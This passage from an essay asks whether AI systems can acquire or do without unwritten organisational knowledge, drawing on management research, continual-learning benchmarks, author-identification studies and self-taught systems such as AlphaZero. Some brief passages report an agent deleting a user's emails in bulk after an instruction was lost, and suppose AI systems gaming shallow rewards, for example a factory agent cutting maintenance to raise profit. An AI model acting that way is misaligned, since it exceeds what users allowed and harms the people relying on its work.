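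Five executives are a very small sample. Lance Kurke and Howard Aldrich repeated the study with four more top managers for *Mintzberg was Right!* (1983) and got similar results, but all nine worked before email was common. In 2018 Michael Porter and Nitin Nohria of Harvard Business School published a larger study that followed 27 chief executives for 13 weeks each. More of a manager's work now leaves a written record, but these chief executives still spent 61 per cent of their working time in face-to-face meetings, compared with 24 per cent on electronic communication.

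In 1971 Mintzberg wanted researchers to describe managerial work precisely enough to model the manager as a programmed system. By 1984 he was comparing the way managers process information to a black box. Pascal Junghans, in *Managers and information*, thinks researchers know little more about this process now.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades rather than years, partly because organisations depend on unwritten knowledge (*AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They accept that AI methods have improved quickly, but distinguish this from building useful products and getting people to adopt them.

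Narayanan and Kapoor start from how AI systems learn by practice. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, since better software let developers test the cars in more realistic conditions and collect better data. But this took more than two decades, because a car that makes mistakes on a real road can kill someone. Narayanan and Kapoor think many ordinary tasks, such as customer service, are more like driving than chess. Mistakes in these tasks are less dangerous, but still serious enough to make learning from real experience difficult.

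Narayanan and Kapoor argue that developers cannot avoid this slow practice by training a model on company records, because organisations leave much of their knowledge unwritten, and even less of it is in a form that a model could learn passively. They conclude that AI systems will have to learn in use, separately in each sector and, for more complex tasks, perhaps separately in each organisation. That would limit rapid learning in parallel. Companies may also refuse to share sensitive data with AI developers, and in fields such as healthcare the law may forbid it. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that learning something new about organisations may require experiments on them, which societies will rightly restrict.

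The weakest step in Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the inference that if AI has to learn in each company separately, it will learn slowly. A thousand copies of a model could work in a thousand companies at once, so the conclusion depends on lessons not passing from one company to another. There is some evidence for this among people. Eric Darr, Linda Argote and Dennis Epple (1995) followed 36 pizza shops in Pennsylvania owned by ten franchisees. Costs fell as the shops gained experience, and a shop benefited from the experience of others with the same owner but not from that of shops with different owners, although all were in the same franchise.

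An AI supplier could be in the position of a single owner if its customers let it carry lessons from one to another. Whether they will depends mostly on trust and contracts, so privacy seems to matter more than whether the knowledge is tacit. Some knowledge would not be worth carrying, such as the fact that a particular production manager keeps his promises. That is useful only in his company, and a newcomer can learn it only there.

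### Few cases and slow results

Better records would help, but even a complete record of a company's major decisions would be hard to learn from. Suppose that one approach to acquisitions succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another succeeds 40 per cent of the time, which is a large difference by business standards. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference with a standard statistical test, a researcher would need data on about 95 acquisitions of each kind. A company that makes two acquisitions a year would take about 95 years to make that many.

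Data from many companies would give a larger sample, but the companies would differ from one another, and the results would still come slowly. It may take five years to learn whether a new factory was a good idea. By then the market has changed and the people who chose the site may have left. *Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) uses the term "superstitious learning" for cases where people feel sure they have learned from experience but have misunderstood what caused the result.

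Andrew Henderson, Michael Raynor and Mumtaz Ahmed (2012) calculated how often American companies would have long runs of high performance by chance alone. The actual number of runs was higher, so some companies did have a lasting advantage. But luck could explain the records of many of the companies that popular business books hold up as examples. An AI trained on those books would learn to imitate some companies that had merely been lucky.

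Like the manager who refuses a refund, a company rarely learns what its other option would have led to. Football clubs are easier to compare than most businesses, because many similar clubs play each other every week. Allard Bruinshoofd and Bas ter Weel (2003) studied Dutch clubs that sacked their manager after a run of bad results. Results then improved, but they improved at least as fast at clubs that had an equally bad run and kept their manager. A company that dismisses its sales director after a poor year has no such comparison to show whether the dismissal helped.

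Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us (for now)* describes a review of 102 randomised trials of programmes to help people find work, such as training and wage subsidies. The recorded features of the programmes and their circumstances explained only about 30 per cent of the variation in results. The article suggests that the unrecorded skill of the people who ran the programmes may account for part of the rest, but acknowledges that measurement error or variables that nobody collected might too.

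These difficulties are worst at the top of a company. Routine decisions are easier to learn from. An online shop sets thousands of prices, sees within days how customers respond, and can test two prices on randomly chosen groups of customers. A lender waits longer to see whether loans are repaid, but it has many borrowers. Companies have used software for such decisions for years. The difference in feedback is enough to explain why software works for these decisions and not for senior executives' decisions, without a theory of tacit knowledge.

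### How much companies forget

If a company remembers by doing, its skill should decline when it stops or slows production. Economists have tried to measure this decline, starting from evidence that firms get better at a task without being able to say exactly why. In *Tacit Knowledge and the Future of Work Debate*, Michael Piore describes factories in which engineers install new machines and then hand them over to operators with less formal training. The operators come to understand the machines in their own way, but have great trouble explaining what they know. Piore also cites the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, where productivity rose by 2 per cent a year for 15 years, or about 35 per cent in total, without new investment.

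To estimate forgetting, researchers treat experience as a stock that production adds to and time wears away:

experience this month = λ × experience last month + units produced this month

λ is the share of the company's knowledge that survives from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the company loses none of it. The researchers find the value of λ that best accounts for the labour needed to make each unit.

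Argote, Sara Beckman and Epple (1990) estimated how quickly knowledge faded at the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a standard cargo vessel, during the Second World War. Their estimate implied that a yard that stopped building would lose almost all its knowledge within a year. Peter Thompson (2007) returned to the Liberty ships with better data and found much slower forgetting. Lanier Benkard (2000) found that the labour needed to build each of Lockheed's TriStar airliners fell at first, then rose again when Lockheed cut production in the 1970s.

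| Study | Product | Experience kept after a month | Experience kept after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argote, Beckman and Epple | Liberty ships | 75% | 3% |
| Thompson | Liberty ships | about 94–96% | about half to two-thirds |
| Benkard | TriStar airliner | 96% | 61% |

Thompson's and Benkard's figures are more believable than the first estimate, and still large. The shipyards and Lockheed kept their drawings, so missing drawings do not explain the loss. Some of the loss may not have been knowledge, because a factory that cuts output often keeps more workers than it needs for a while, which also raises the labour per unit.

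Some companies manage to store what they learn. Steven Levitt, John List and Chad Syverson (2013) studied a car plant that was starting to build new models. Defects fell quickly in the first weeks, and when a second shift started later, its workers did about as well as the first shift almost from the start. The researchers concluded that most of the learning had gone into the plant's systems and procedures rather than its workers. This is encouraging for AI because a model can read procedures.

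The effect of a chief executive's absence is harder to interpret. Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon (2020) found that Danish companies became less profitable when their chief executive was in hospital, but not when another senior executive was. But chief executives have authority as well as knowledge, so profits may have fallen simply because nobody else could authorise decisions.

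### The Indian textile experiment

The strongest evidence that outsiders can teach good management comes from *Does Management Matter?* (2013), an experiment by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues at 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants from an international firm listed 38 management practices that were standard in well-run factories elsewhere, such as recording every defect, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock. The researchers randomly assigned 14 plants to a treatment group and six to a control group. All 20 received a month of diagnosis, and the treatment plants then received four months of help adopting the practices.

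The treatment plants increased their use of the listed practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 in the control plants. Their productivity rose by 17 per cent in the first year relative to the control plants. Within three years, the firms that had received the help were also opening more plants. Many owners said they had not adopted the practices before because they had not heard of them or did not believe they would be profitable.

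This counts against the view that companies run mainly on local knowledge that nobody can write down. One list worked across the whole group, so the consultants did not need a different theory for each firm. The firms lacked explicit knowledge that any management textbook contains. A language model has presumably read that material, and a chatbot could have given the owners the same list.

But it's unclear whether the list alone would have helped. The control plants had a month with the consultants and changed much less, so the months of practical help seem to have mattered. The firms also started from a low level, and better-run companies may have less to gain from a textbook. When the researchers went back in 2017, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, and one of the most common explanations was that managers had left. Even practices that fit on a list of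 38 items seem to need someone at the plant who insists on them. The practices had spread widely to other plants of the same firms but hardly at all to other firms, much as experience did among the pizza shops.

### Whether AI needs to know how a company works

Ethan Mollick, who teaches management at the Wharton School, goes further in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* (2025), arguing that many companies don't have defined processes. He cites a study by Ruthanne Huising in which teams of employees mapped everything their company did and found duplicated work and whole processes whose output nobody used. A manager showed the map to the chief executive, who admitted that his grasp of the company was imaginary. The "garbage can" is an old theory of organisations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers come together more or less at random. Mollick thinks the theory exaggerates,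 but that it explains why companies find AI hard to introduce, since traditional automation needs defined processes.

The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that AI researchers repeatedly built human expertise into their programs, only for general methods with more computing power to do better. Mollick asks whether the same might happen in companies. A company could define what a good sales report looks like and use reinforcement learning to train an AI system to produce one, instead of documenting how people do it. The system would find its own method, so the unwritten procedures would no longer matter.

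Mollick recognised that his evidence was slight. He asked two AI agents to chart the progress of chess computers. One had detailed instructions from its developers on how to work, while OpenAI had trained the other on the results of its work. OpenAI's agent found better sources and produced a working spreadsheet. Mollick claimed only that it would probably improve faster, not that it was better overall, and he left open whether companies would be like chess.

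The comparison with chess is doubtful, because chess has a definite winner and a program can play millions of games. Most of a company's important decisions have neither advantage. Someone also has to recognise a good sales report, and that may require the knowledge Mollick hopes to do without. An experienced sales director will notice that a forecast relies on an order the customer keeps postponing. A model can learn from the scores she gives reports, but a simpler measure, such as whether a report is complete and well laid out, would only teach it to produce reports that look good.

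A process may also serve a purpose that its output doesn't show. One reader of Mollick's essay, a consultant to non-profit organisations, replied that a meeting that produces nothing useful may still hold a team together. Nelson and Winter's truces are similar. An AI system rewarded only for output could break such a truce, and its score wouldn't fall until people began to resign.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the bitter lesson for products altogether. They point out that social media companies use increasingly general models to recommend posts, yet still need about a million lines of hand-written code around those models. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to their essay, argues that this claim is already out of date, because AI now writes much of the code at some companies. That is a good answer to the point about hand-writing, but it does not show that the code is unnecessary.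 Whoever writes the code, human or AI, still has to find out what the company wants it to do.

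## The case that the missing ability is learning on the job

A new employee mostly learns what her company wants by working there. She finds out that "urgent" means today when one director writes it and this month when another does, and after six months she rarely has to ask. Some writers on AI think that models lack this ability to keep learning, and that this matters more than any gap in their training data. If they are right, a company could record every meeting and hand over every file, and a model would still be little better at the job in its sixth month than in its first week.

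### Lee's comparison with temporary workers

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, in *I don't think we are close to "AI scientists"* (2026), accepts that models have plenty of tacit knowledge, which he calls implicit. For example, they can sometimes name the author of an unpublished passage without being able to say how. But they gained nearly all of this knowledge in training. Lee thinks a model's ability to pick up new patterns falls sharply once its weights are fixed, whereas people form new associations and hunches all day.

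Lee compares an AI agent to an office that takes a different worker from a temp agency every week instead of hiring someone permanently. Each worker has good general training and spends several hours at the end of the week writing up what she did, and her replacement reads the notes on Monday. This might work for a receptionist or a plumber, whose appointments are mostly unrelated, but it would work badly where people serve the same clients for years or spend months on one research question. As an intern at Google in 2010, Lee needed weeks of reading before he could write the few lines of code that added a column to a database.

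Lee doesn't think longer notes would solve the problem. After more than 20 years of writing about technology and economics, he has hunches and half-formed theories that he could not put on paper for another journalist. He often becomes convinced of something well before he can prove it, and he suspects that scientists and business leaders do too. If original ideas start this way, an agent that passes on only what it can put into words keeps losing the hunches that lead to them. Lee therefore doubts that OpenAI's planned "automated AI researcher" is close, and he expects deep thinking to require people for at least the next few years.

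Lee concedes that speed makes up for some of this. A model can read 100,000 words in seconds, and an agent can go through hundreds of rounds of reading, working and writing notes while a person does one. He thinks this could bring progress on fairly hard problems but would still leave many jobs out of reach.

### What an agent keeps

Whether the comparison holds depends on how agents store what they have done. Suppose an agent spends a week checking suppliers' invoices, and a manager corrects it whenever it queries one it shouldn't.

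1. At first the context window holds everything: the invoices, the agent's queries and the manager's corrections. The model can respond to a pattern in the corrections that nobody has stated. Lee puts the limit for leading models at about a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Developers try to stay well below it, because long contexts are expensive and models use them less reliably.
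2. As the window fills, the software around the model deletes older material or has the model replace it with a summary, a step called compaction. The summary survives. The original corrections leave the window, along with any pattern in them that the summary fails to mention.
3. The agent also writes notes to files. These last indefinitely and keep their exact wording, so they suit code, lists and instructions. They contain only what the agent could state and thought worth stating.
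4. A fresh instance of the model starts with an empty window and reads the files. It has its general training and whatever notes it opens.

Compaction can remove even a plain instruction. Lee describes a woman who asked her agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to delete them. Compaction removed the instruction not to delete, and the agent began deleting her emails in bulk.

The CLE Team's *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional work, gives a general formula for learning from experience. An agent has weights θ and a stored state s, which includes its notes and saved procedures. Experience e updates one or both:

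(new θ, new s) = U(θ, s, e)

In an agent with fixed weights, the updating rule U changes only s, so Lee's claim amounts to saying that s can hold only explicit knowledge. This is the weakest point in his argument, because files can hold the original record as well as notes about it. If the agent saves the invoices and the manager's corrections, a fresh instance can load them all. Because the new instance has the same weights as its predecessor, it should respond to these records in much the same way, including to patterns that neither instance could describe. A temporary worker's replacement could not do this, because she has a different brain and a different past.

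But the record has to fit in the model's context window. If an employee reads, hears and writes 20,000 words in a working day, she gets through about 2.5 million words in six months. That is more than three times what fits into a million tokens, and it leaves out everything else she sees.

### Patel's version and Kokotajlo's reply

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had made a similar argument in June 2025, after spending more than 100 hours trying to get models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips for his show. He rated them five out of ten and complained that they stayed there, while his human editors kept improving because they noticed for themselves what the audience liked. He compared using a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at the first mistake and giving the next one written instructions, which would not teach anyone to play however good the instructions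 became.

Patel did see models improve within a session. When he rewrote a bad paragraph, the model's suggestions for the next one got better, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, often undid an improvement it had worked out with him, because the summary left out the reason for it.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that AI companies pay for large numbers of training exercises that teach models to use a web browser or build a financial model in Excel. He thinks this spending makes little sense if models will soon learn such skills on the job. But a company might still prefer to train a model in a skill once and give every user a copy, even if each copy could learn the skill separately.

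Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI system would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied beneath the essay that he agreed with most of it but would give even odds of this happening by the end of 2028. He expects AI to become better than the best human programmers before it can learn jobs this way. That would speed up AI research, so an advance that looks seven years away could arrive within months. In his scenario, developers first retrain their models every week, then every day, partly on data from real work, and later find a more elegant method.

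This reply assumes that AI can take over much of AI research before it can learn on the job. Lee would disagree, because he thinks research is one of the jobs that most need such learning. The four-year gap between the two forecasts therefore comes largely from disagreement about how much of AI research is fast, checkable programming and how much relies on hunches that build up over months.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also replied to Patel. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Models are worse than people at judging their own work and need more examples, but he considers these differences of degree. He expects developers to compensate with computing power and far more data, and to automate AI research before models can match the best people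 at learning from a few cases. He thinks that fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would have fixed Patel's transcripts, and that nobody had yet turned this into an easy product.

### Learning with fixed weights

The improvement that Patel saw within a session is called in-context learning. A model usually does better on a new case if the user puts a few worked examples in the context window, even though its weights do not change and nobody has stated a rule. Models can therefore form new hunches about what they encounter in use for as long as the examples stay in the window, so Lee overstates the limitation when he writes that they seem to lack this ability.

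In a later essay, Patel suggests that models may be able to learn a job without any change to their weights if in-context learning becomes good enough over long enough periods. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* likewise proposes using long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation instead of updating weights. Several tests from 2026 measure how much agents with fixed weights improve with experience.

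For *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa, Glaze and colleagues ran each agent twice, with and without its earlier experience. In one of their six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with uninformative table names, where some prices are in cents and others in dollars. An agent that remembers these quirks needs fewer queries. The researchers calculate:

gain = (score with experience − score without) ÷ (maximum score − score without)

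An agent that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has gained 15 of the 60 points it could have gained, or 25 per cent. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its full history in its context window, averaged 25.4 per cent. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

*Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 text games with hidden and often perverse rules. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps a player get promoted and hard work does not. Each agent played a game five or ten times. GPT-6 Astra's average score was 23.8 points higher in the last rounds than in the first, and Claude Opus 5 gained 27.1 points running in Claude Code. In a simpler set-up, Opus 5 gained 11.4 points with a record of earlier rounds and lost 5.1 without one, so the experience helped.

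Both studies also provide evidence about what notes leave out, because they compared the same model when given its full record and when given only notes drawn from it. The first three rows of the table show gain as a percentage of the possible gain, and the last two show it in points.

| Study | Model | Gain with full record | Gain with written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asawa and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 18.2% |
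| Asawa and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 7.8% |
| Asawa and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi K3 | 16.9 | 14.8 |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 11.4 | 11.6 |

The full record did better in three of the five comparisons, and the difference for Gemini is within the margin of error. Notes do seem to lose something, though less for some models than for others, but the lost knowledge need not be tacit. In a game about combining ingredients to make gems, one agent saw a single combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked. It kept this mistaken rule after discarding the explicit evidence. This supports Patel's complaint about summaries more than Lee's point about hunches.

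The strongest agents in the games could also look back at earlier feedback, run calculations and check a plan before they acted. Li and colleagues compared them with 21 to 30 students per game. The best student in each game peaked at an average of 84.3 points, against 81.8 for Opus 5 in Claude Code. But the agent gained more between the first and last rounds (27.1 points against 21.6), even though its average over repeated runs was being compared with the best of more than 20 people. So a model with fixed weights can learn about as much over five or ten rounds as a very good student. The students varied their tactics more. After a worse round, the top three students beat their previous best in the next one 33 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for agents.

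### Recall and judgement

An agent can improve by remembering facts, such as which prices are in cents, without getting better at deciding what to do. Much of the improvement that Asawa and colleagues found looks like this. Their best system learned most clearly in sales forecasting and in a radio task where it had to remember which channels it had seen in use. It learned almost nothing about poker opponents or from a series of epidemiological studies full of misleading correlations. Sales forecasting may call for some judgement, but the weak results came in tasks where an experienced person's judgement should matter most.

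The games provide better evidence of improved judgement. In one, Opus 5 knew which rooms of a haunted inn were safe for which guests, but it assigned them to suit the first arrivals and had no safe room left for a later guest. In the next round, it saved rooms for the guests with the fewest options. In another game, it applied what it had learned about earlier bosses to new ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch. Some weaker agents remembered which menu position had worked but not why, so they chose it again after the menu had changed.

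These are real improvements in decisions, but each lasted only a few rounds, and the designers could write down every rule in the game. A manager's sense of which customers are about to leave might be harder to state, and she would not find out within minutes whether she was right.

*Continual Learning Exam* is closer to office work. It has 120 tasks, each made up of five linked assignments written by professionals. In one task, an agent lists the faults in an old processor design, repairs them, and later writes warnings for customers who bought the chips. The best system, Opus 5 in Claude Code, passed 47.7 per cent of the 600 assignments, with one chance to revise each after feedback. It completed all five assignments in 28 of the 120 tasks and worked for about 59 hours in total.

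Those numbers reflect the difficulty of the work more than the agent's ability to learn. An agent that fails one assignment forfeits the rest of the task, so the pass rate would fall from the first assignment to the fifth even if the agent remembered everything. The test's designers point out that isolating the effect of what the agent retained would require a separate comparison in which its memory is reset before every task. Also, much of what the agent needs from earlier assignments consists of documents and findings, which notes preserve well.

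### Changing the weights

All three tests kept the weights fixed, so they cannot show whether changing them would help. The main obstacle to doing that is catastrophic forgetting. A model uses the same weights for many skills, and training that adjusts them to fit new examples can damage what it learned before. IBM's *AI inches toward a more human kind of memory* describes three common remedies. Developers can mix old examples into the new training, add extra capacity for new skills, or make important weights harder to change. The last of these adds a penalty to the loss:

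total loss = loss on new examples + Σ importance × (new weight − old weight)²

A weight that mattered a great deal to an earlier task has a high importance value, so training changes it only if doing so greatly reduces error on the new examples.

Jessy Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, reduced forgetting by changing only a small part of a model. When they trained all the weights on new facts, the model's score on a set of older questions fell by 89 per cent. When they updated only the memory entries that the new facts used unusually heavily, the model learned as much and its score fell by 11 per cent. This is good evidence that developers can reduce forgetting. But the experiment tested the learning of facts, so it doesn't show that a model would acquire an experienced employee's judgement in the same way.

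A commercial example comes closer. Cursor, which makes programming software, said in September 2025 that several times a day it retrains the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people accept. By the company's account, one new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and users accepted them 28 per cent more often. The model had partly learned when to suggest nothing, without a programmer having to state a rule. The improvement also lasted, because it was in the model's weights. But Cursor handles hundreds of millions of requests a day and learns within seconds whether a user accepts a suggestion. A laboratory choosing its next experiment gets far less feedback.

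Some people in the industry expect the general problem of continual learning to be solved soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying in August 2025 that it may be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Richard Sutton, who has founded a company to build agents that never stop learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. All three have a commercial interest in being right, and no published test yet shows a general model getting steadily better at a professional job over months.

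Developers also have a reason to keep weights fixed even if they can overcome forgetting. Gabe Goodhart of IBM points out that customers trust a model partly because its behaviour stays the same from day to day, and that a model still learning on the job might behave differently for each user. A company would have to keep testing such a model after putting it to work, much as it reviews employees after their probation period.

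## The case that models can acquire or do without unwritten knowledge

A model's weights already hold a great deal that nobody put into words. From this, some people conclude that models can learn tacit knowledge from ordinary text. Others expect AI systems to develop their own know-how through practice, without needing human records. The AI company Anthropic says that AI research could speed up greatly even if models never acquire good research taste.

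### Naming an author from unpublished prose

In 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted 125 words of an unpublished draft about a television series into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written it. Claude named her. *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, describes how Claude also identified her from a draft school progress report and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. A friend got the same result on his own computer, so Claude was not relying on her account details. But its explanations were often nonsense. One was that effective altruists, a movement she has links with, famously love a film she had reviewed. Piper thinks the model picks up tics in her prose and makes up an explanation afterwards.

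Other writers had similar results. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes Megan McArdle, who found that Claude could name her from 1,441 words of one unpublished novel and 1,132 words of another. ChatGPT identified Lee from nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay about a theft of maple syrup, but replied that nothing in the text amounted to a fingerprint. This resembles Polanyi's example of recognising a face in a crowd. *Looking for the inner music* (Hicke and Mimno, 2025) had already found that language models can identify the characteristics of much shorter literary passages than scholars had thought feasible.

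A few well-known journalists are a poor sample. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger test, using 15,136 anonymous reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for a machine-learning conference in 2020. The organisers had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised the answers. With no web access and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer 55 per cent of the time.

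Some of this may be explicit knowledge of who works on what. In a test on 34 new papers, Claude Opus 5.5 could name an author from five keywords in 12 per cent of cases, from the title and abstract in 53 per cent, and from the full text in 76 per cent. Much of its accuracy therefore seems to come from the topic, and the gain from the full text may reflect arguments and citations as well as style. A separate set of 398 private reviews gives better evidence about style. When Desai and colleagues had an AI model reword these reviews while keeping their content, the accuracy of the two models they tested fell from about 41 to 15 per cent.

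Newer models also give more sensible reasons than those Piper got. In a sample of explanations, a model with web search found support for 96 per cent of the claims it could check. But even a true claim about an author may not be what led the model to the name.

Models can also draw on what they have absorbed when they write. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the usernames of people on Reddit and the forums they used, and asked it to write two comments in each person's style. They then showed it the comments and asked who had written them. It named the intended person from at least one imitation 45 per cent of the time for users it said it knew well and had already identified from real comments, but never for users it neither knew nor could identify. The model was judging its own imitations, so a human reader might have found them less convincing.

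The best objection to all this is that the knowledge was in the written record. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69 per cent of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in a forum over the past year, but only 2 per cent of those by people who had not posted there. Letting it reason for longer raised its accuracy from 8 to 38 per cent on users about whom it had learned a little, but only from 0 to 8 per cent on users about whom it had learned nothing. Everything a writer publishes shows her habits, but there may be no trace of why a scientist dropped an idea before writing it up. Author identification is good evidence that models can learn what nobody can state, which was Polanyi's problem, but it tells us very little about whether they can acquire knowledge that people kept secret or only spoke.

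In one of Piper's tests, Claude could not identify a friend of hers who had published very little, but it guessed two other members of the same online chat group. Piper suggests that people pick up habits of style from their circle. If so, a model may learn some of a community's unstated habits from the members who do publish. A reader suggested instead that Claude guesses Piper because she is known for running such tests.

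### Davies's conditions for tacit knowledge

A sceptic could accept these results and still ask whether anything inside the model deserves to be called knowledge. In 1990, the philosopher Martin Davies proposed a way to decide. In his narrower, technical sense of "tacit knowledge", a system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it contains no statement of the rule but has an internal mechanism that makes it behave as the rule describes. In *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025), the philosopher Céline Budding explains Davies's three conditions for tacit knowledge with an imaginary network that completes sentences about tourist attractions with "Paris" or "Berlin".

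1. Semantic description: the inputs and outputs must mean something, as sentences about the Eiffel Tower and the names of cities do.
2. Causal systematicity: inputs that share a pattern must produce their outputs through a shared mechanism. One mechanism should handle every sentence about where the Eiffel Tower is, however a person words it. A network that had memorised each sentence separately might give the same answers, but it would fail this condition.
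3. Syntactic structure: those inputs must have a property in common inside the network that sends them to the shared mechanism. For example, one unit might become active whenever the Eiffel Tower comes up.

Davies thought that neural networks of the kind now in use fail the condition of syntactic structure. They represent a word as a pattern of activity across many units, and the pattern changes with context. The word "coffee" produces slightly different patterns in "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee". These patterns may therefore share no property that would cause the same mechanism to process both, and without such a property the network also lacks causal systematicity.

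Budding replies that the network's representations of inputs need only be similar, not identical. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and training gives words with similar meanings similar lists. The model can then process related inputs in the same way even though no single property is common to all of them.

Her evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) on GPT-J, an early language model. They disrupted its internal activity until it got a factual question wrong, then restored the activity piece by piece to find which part brought the right answer back. They then changed the weights there to alter a fact, for example so that the model placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and its answers about other things mostly stayed the same. If it had memorised each sentence separately,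 the edit should have changed only one of them.

The edits did not always work so cleanly, and Budding calls the evidence preliminary. Peter Hase and colleagues (2023) found that edits in other parts of the network worked about as well, so Meng's method may not show where a model stores a fact. Davies could also object that similar embeddings make a shared mechanism likely but do not guarantee it. That objection seems less serious, since the edits test for the mechanism directly.

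The bigger limitation is that the Eiffel Tower's location is explicit knowledge, stated in many texts. Budding makes a good case that a model can hold such facts in a form nobody has stated. She doesn't show, or claim to show, that a model can acquire an experimenter's judgement.

A model may also have know-how without being able to justify its answers. *Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) argues that neural networks produce know-how but generally not knowledge with a rationale, because people cannot see how the networks work. The lack of a rationale matters little when anyone can check the answer, as with the name of an author, but it matters more when a model recommends a year of laboratory work and the head of the laboratory has to decide whether to pay for it.

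### Learning by practice

A system that learns by practice does not need people to have recorded anything. The standard example is AlphaZero, the self-taught chess program. Its developers at Google DeepMind gave it the rules but no human games. For each position, its neural network produced a probability p for every legal move and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. A search program then used the network to look several moves ahead and arrived at improved move probabilities, π. After each game, the training program adjusted the weights to reduce this loss, along with a small term that keeps the weights from growing too large:

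loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the actual result, 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If the network valued a position at 0.6, the first part is (−1 − 0.6)², or 2.56, if the player lost and 0.16 if the player won. The second part moves the probability the network initially gave each move towards the probability produced by the search.

AlphaZero played about 44 million games in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and overtook a leading conventional chess program after about four hours. Its moves show that it can judge positions well, but nobody has written down how it does this, and it did not learn the skill from human players.

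David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should now learn mainly from their own experience. They think that developers are running short of high-quality human data, and that imitating people cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. They propose agents that act over months or years and learn from measured consequences, such as profit, exam results or energy use. People now often score a model's answer before anyone has tried it, and Silver and Sutton object that a model trained this way cannot discover a strategy that its raters fail to appreciate.

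An older argument about discovery supports them. Polanyi started from a puzzle in Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can search for an answer, when they either know it already or would not recognise it. He concluded that a scientist must already have a tacit sense of the answer. According to Chuma and colleagues, Herbert Simon, an economist and pioneer of AI, replied in 1976 that a person can know exactly what would count as a solution without having one. In his view, discovery then needs only a generator that proposes candidates and a test that checks them. Simon also thought people could, in principle, state the information that guides such a search.

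Google DeepMind's AlphaProof supports the first part of his reply. It learned by attempting proofs of about 80 million mathematical statements, using Lean to test them. In a later system, AlphaProof Nexus, language models edit draft proofs and Lean checks each change. AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. These systems have learned where to look for proofs, but nobody can state what they learned. Chuma and colleagues conclude that the test has moved the tacit part of the search into the weights without removing it. If they are right, Polanyi was correct that discovery relies on unstated judgement, but a machine can develop some of that judgement through practice.

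### Slow, costly and ambiguous results

Research and business seldom give results as quickly, cheaply and clearly as a game or a formal proof does, which also weakens Mollick's comparison of companies with chess. AlphaZero played 44 million games in training for chess, and a laboratory that could run 100 experiments a day would need about 1,200 years to run that many. A language model should need far fewer attempts, because it has already learned from a very large body of human writing, whereas AlphaZero started with random moves.

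But results outside games are also harder to interpret. When a new material fails to form, the idea may be wrong or the furnace may have been too cool. A measurable reward can mislead. An agent that runs a factory and learns from annual profit might cut maintenance, and its score would keep rising until the machines broke down. Silver and Sutton suggest that users could adjust the reward as they see its effects. But someone would have to realise in time that profit had become misleading, which takes the kind of experience the agent was supposed to acquire for itself. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that practice in the physical world takes time. A new drug still needs trials, for example, and they think such delays may naturally slow AI's self-improvement.

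Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes an experiment that shows how much agents can achieve when their work can be scored quickly. Agents based on Claude investigated whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They were scored on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and devised the scoring. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so at least part of what the agents found was specific to the set-up they had practised on.

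### How much taste progress requires

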